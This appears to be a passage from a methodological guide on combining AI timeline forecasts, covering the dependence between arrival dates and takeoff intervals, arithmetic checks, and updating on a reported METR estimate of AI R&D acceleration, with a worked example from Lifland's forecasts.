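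| Forecast | How it reaches the later milestone | Does it include the interval's uncertainty? | Can the interval depend on the arrival date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Adds one year to SC | No | No |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Dates each milestone | Yes, within the later date | Yes, but readers see only part of it |
| 2023 survey | Asks about each milestone | Unclear, since wording has a large effect | Unclear |
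| Metaculus | Asks for the interval | Yes | No, it averages over arrival dates |
| AI 2027 models | Estimate takeoff from SC in March 2027 | Yes, for that date | No, they cover only one date |
| Davidson's model | Simulates 20% and full automation | Yes, but only up to AGI | Yes, up to AGI |
| GATE | Simulates 20% and full automation | Not in the 2034 figure | Yes, up to AGI |
| METR's simpler model | Stops before takeoff | Only between degrees of automation | Only between degrees of automation |
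| AI Futures Model | Simulates AC through ASI | Yes | Yes, until forecasters adjust the two separately |

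## Checking, updating and reporting a converted forecast

A converted forecast can have a believable median and still contain a mistake, such as a missing tail or an interval that starts at the wrong milestone. A few checks catch most of these mistakes, and starting with the arithmetic saves time.

### Checking the arithmetic

The later milestone must never be more likely than the earlier one to have arrived by a given date. A forecaster can check this by plotting the chance that each milestone has arrived against time. If the later milestone's curve rises above the earlier one's at any point, the conversion is wrong.

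One common cause of the later milestone's curve rising above the first's is dropping the futures in which the later milestone never arrives and rescaling the rest to 100%. The later milestone's curve then reaches 100% even if the first's stops at, say, 95%.

Another cause is mixing forecasters. Mowshowitz gives a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, while the AI Futures Project's range for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 goes up to 65%. A single forecast can't consistently use both figures, because a TED-AI could also do AI research, so a SAR must be at least as likely as a TED-AI by the same date.

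Next, the mean of the converted date must equal the mean arrival date plus the mean interval. In the nine-future example, 6.33 and 4.67 years add up to 11. If a program discards dates more than 20 years away because they don't fit on the chart, the other eight have a mean of only 9.6 years instead of 11, which reveals the mistake. When the tails are too long for a usable mean, a forecaster can cap every simulated T and D at 100 years, add the capped values, and compare the mean of the sums with the sum of the capped means. This test can't detect a wrong assumption about dependence, because dependence doesn't affect the mean.

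### Changing the dependence and the tail

The remaining checks concern the assumptions. The table shows the results for Lifland's August 2026 dates for the automated coder (AC) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, combined with his December 2025 chances of getting from AC to superintelligence (ASI). It uses a normal copula and the fitted curves from earlier.

| Correlation in the copula | 10th percentile for ASI | Median for ASI | Chance of ASI before 2030 |
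|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | spring 2028 | late 2033 | 27% |
| 0 | late 2028 | spring 2035 | 20% |
| −0.5 | late 2029 | spring 2036 | 11% |

A claim fails this check if it is true in one row and false in another. "At least a one-in-four chance of ASI before 2030" fails because it is true only under positive dependence. "At least a one-in-ten chance" passes because it is true in all three rows, though it isn't true under every possible dependence, since the probability could then be anywhere from 0 to 49%.

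To check the tail, an author can rerun the conversion with the longest intervals shortened and then lengthened. The curve for Lifland's interval is extrapolated beyond three years, and it puts 27% of the intervals above five years. If T and D are independent, the median for ASI is spring 2035. It moves to mid-2033 if those long intervals all end at five years, and to mid-2037 if they never end. The 10th percentile stays in late 2028 in both cases. This forecast therefore supports a statement about early arrival much better than it supports a median, and an author who publishes the median should include the range from 2033 to 2037.

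### Comparing the result with a direct forecast

A converted forecast should roughly agree with a direct forecast of the later milestone, if one exists. A large gap means that the two forecasts differ in T, D, the dependence between T and D, or the assumed conditions. Replacing the converted forecast's inputs one at a time with the direct forecaster's own shows which replacement closes the gap.

We can test the conversion on Lifland's forecasts from around the start of 2026. His median was mid-2032 for AC and the start of 2035 for TED-AI, and his median for the interval between them was 1.25 years. If we give that interval the same spread as his estimate of the time from AC to ASI (σ ≈ 1.41) and assume it is independent of the AC date, the converted median for TED-AI is around the start of 2036, about a year later than his direct forecast.

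Either raising the correlation to 0.5 or keeping independence and reducing σ to 1 brings the conversion to early 2035. The comparison shows that something in the first conversion doesn't match Lifland's beliefs, but not which of the two assumptions is wrong. He could settle which by saying how long he would expect the interval to be if AC arrived next year.

### Updating when the first milestone arrives

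Assuming independence does the most harm after the forecast is published, when new evidence requires an update. In the running example, T is 2, 5 or 12 years and D is 1, 3 or 10. Suppose the first milestone arrives in year 2. A forecaster who assumed independence will leave D unchanged and give the later milestone equal chances of arriving in year 3, 5 or 12. But it would arrive in year 3 if T and D had perfect positive dependence, and in year 12 if they had perfect negative dependence.

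Before the news, the mean time to the later milestone was 11 years in all three cases. Afterwards, the means are 6.7, 3 and 12 years. A wrong assumption about dependence originally affected only the shape of the forecast, but it now affects the mean too, so people who believed they might have ten years left to prepare could have one year.

Time passing without the first milestone is also informative. If it still hasn't arrived when year 3 begins, T must be 5 or 12. The mean interval stays at 4.7 years if the interval is independent of T, but rises to 6.5 under perfect positive dependence, because the shortest interval was paired with the earliest value of T, which has been ruled out.

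### Deciding which input the evidence affects

Most evidence arrives before the milestone is reached, and a forecaster has to work out whether it affects the arrival date, the interval or both. In the April 2026 update from Kokotajlo and colleagues, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long AI's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. If that reflects faster progress in general, it should bring AC forward and shorten the interval after it.

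He also cut the time horizon he thought AC requires. Making a first milestone like AC easier brings it forward but lengthens the interval after it, so the date of superintelligence may hardly change. Subtracting the same number of months from the dates of all later milestones would therefore be a mistake.

Some evidence affects only the interval. When the AI Futures Project added training runs to its model in August, takeoff became somewhat slower, even though the forecasters' dates for AC moved slightly earlier in the same update.

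The simplest update for a shared cause is a single pace factor, like the 65% that Lifland and Kokotajlo applied to AI 2027. They raised it to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. The higher factor shortens the stretched takeoff from about 18 months to 16 and makes it start earlier.

### METR's estimate

Much stronger evidence arrived in November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They also held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true speedup were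 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public measurement is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. A chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows that the index's growth rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. That is a 1.9-fold increase, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave increases from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and including models from all developers gave a 1.4-fold increase.

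METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, though factors other than AI probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025. Applying METR's guess of 80% for AI's current share to the extra 0.9 gives the AI Futures Project's 1.7-fold speed-up:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than double the research labor. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both research labor and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the current increase in labor at roughly 10 times.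 Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about 12 times.

An increase of that size affects both inputs, so it is a reason to update both. However, a shortage of compute for experiments could limit how much the increase shortens the takeoff.

### Whether the interval shortened too

Lifland and colleagues published their revision five days after METR's report. The two sets of forecasts compare as follows:

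| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 | All authors: likely in 2027 |
| TED-AI before 2028 | At most about 20% for Lifland, 34% for Halstead and 54% for Kokotajlo | 35–65% |

The August limits for TED-AI come from the first check above, which is that TED-AI can't be more likely than AC by the same date. The limits are the chances of AC before 2028 on curves fitted to the August percentiles. The probabilities the forecasters actually gave TED-AI were presumably well below these limits.

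Kokotajlo's median for SAR moved about a year or more earlier, from about the end of 2028 into 2027. TED-AI also became more likely, most clearly in Lifland's forecast. But an earlier SAR makes an early TED-AI more likely even if the interval between them stays the same, so this increase doesn't prove that the interval got shorter.

Lifland's older interval from AC to TED-AI, which has a median of 1.25 years, gives a better test. With that interval and the same borrowed spread, the chance of TED-AI before 2028 would be only 47% even if AC had arrived on the day of the November update. For the chance to reach 35%, AC would have to be practically certain to arrive by April 2027. Most of the 35–65% range therefore requires a shorter interval than Lifland's older one.

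The average interval could have become shorter for two reasons. The forecasters may now expect a faster takeoff after any given arrival date. Or they may have the same expectations as before about what follows an early arrival, but now consider early arrivals more likely. Keeping only the simulated runs that match METR's estimate has the second effect, because those runs already paired early dates with fast takeoffs. The published figures don't distinguish between the two explanations, but in both cases a reader who moved the arrival date and kept the old average interval would have dated TED-AI later than these forecasters expect.

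Their SAR dates vary more by method than the headline suggests. The filtered model's median is February 2027. Extrapolating research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates gives late 2027, and extrapolating the staff's reported speed-ups gives mid-2028. These three extrapolations leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates may be too late. They also draw on much of the same evidence from one company, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

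### Redacted evidence and sceptical replies

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to 凤凰网, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that a public curve supports the 1.9-fold figure, while the 80% and 1.7 figures depend far more on METR's judgment of data that isn't public. The forecasters also warn that they wrote the update quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

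With METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the overall pace, the same 80% share gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The hidden part therefore matters a great deal, because the speed-up matches his expectation at the low end of METR's plausible range but is far above it at the middle.

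Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 treats the estimate as exact. A more cautious forecaster would weight each run by how likely METR's report would be if that run were true. Suppose the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 was 4% beforehand, the limit from the forecasters' most aggressive model. If the report is ten times as likely with that speed-up as without it, the chance rises to 29%, and if it is fifty times as likely, to 68%.

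However, the starting figure of 4% may have been too low. Mowshowitz points out that an Anthropic document had already estimated at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks earlier, and he thinks people should have updated then. From a starting figure of 20%, a report with a likelihood ratio of 10 is enough to raise the probability to 71%. Forecasters who had already counted the earlier evidence should update less in November, or they will count some of it twice.

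In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) raises the most important objection for a conversion, arguing that METR's findings are evidence only about automating AI research. Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed those findings. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually think the delay comes after SAR, for example because AI would need data from fields outside AI research. METR didn't study that step. On this view, the November evidence should change T but not D. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the question.

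Mowshowitz disagrees with the AI Futures Project about the other input. He expects SAR somewhat later but thinks TED-AI would follow quickly. Some invented figures show how differently the two objections work. They assume that SAR is equally likely in every month of 2027, if it comes that year, and that the interval to TED-AI is exponential:

| | SAR in 2027 | Median interval to TED-AI | TED-AI before 2028 |
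|---|---|---|---|
| Early SAR, short interval | 60% | 4 months | 35% |
| Later SAR, short interval | 45% | 4 months | 26% |
| Early SAR, long interval | 60% | 2 years | 9% |

In this example, doubt about the interval lowers the chance of TED-AI far more than doubt about SAR does. Tadepalli's objection therefore deserves more attention than arguments over whether SAR comes in 2027 or 2028. The objection doesn't refute positive dependence, though, because the same AI should also help with some of the work after SAR.

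Two other objections concern the arrival date. Tadepalli suspects that part of the acceleration came from more compute for experiments, which METR did not rule out as it did training compute. If so, AI's share of the acceleration would be smaller. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from benchmarks with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks AI completes at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks, so it may overstate progress on messier work. If it does, SAR would arrive later, and the interval between SAR and TED-AI could also be longer, because much of what separates them is messy work in other fields.

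### What to publish with a conversion

A published conversion should give both inputs, with their percentiles, dates and milestone definitions, so that readers can replace either one when it goes out of date. It should state the conditions and the milestone until which they must hold. It should also state the assumed dependence and the reason for it, so that readers can work out which news should change both inputs. The result should include at least a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile, along with the range under other assumptions about dependence.

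All of this fits in a paragraph. Here is a statement that someone could have published in August 2026 from Lifland's figures:

> This forecast for superintelligence (ASI) combines two forecasts by Eli Lifland. His August 2026 forecast for the automated coder (AC) has a 10th percentile of June 2027, a median of January 2030 and a 90th percentile of October 2070. In December 2025, he gave a 30% chance of getting from AC to ASI within one year and 60% within three. Probabilities for longer intervals come from extrapolating with a lognormal curve. The forecast assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible until ASI arrives. It uses a normal copula with a correlation of 0.5 between the time to AC and the time from AC to ASI, because AI that speeds up research should shorten both. The 10th percentile for ASI is spring 2028, the median is late 2033 and the 90th percentile is after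 2070. The chance of ASI before 2030 is 27%. It would be 20% if the two periods were independent and 11% with a correlation of −0.5.
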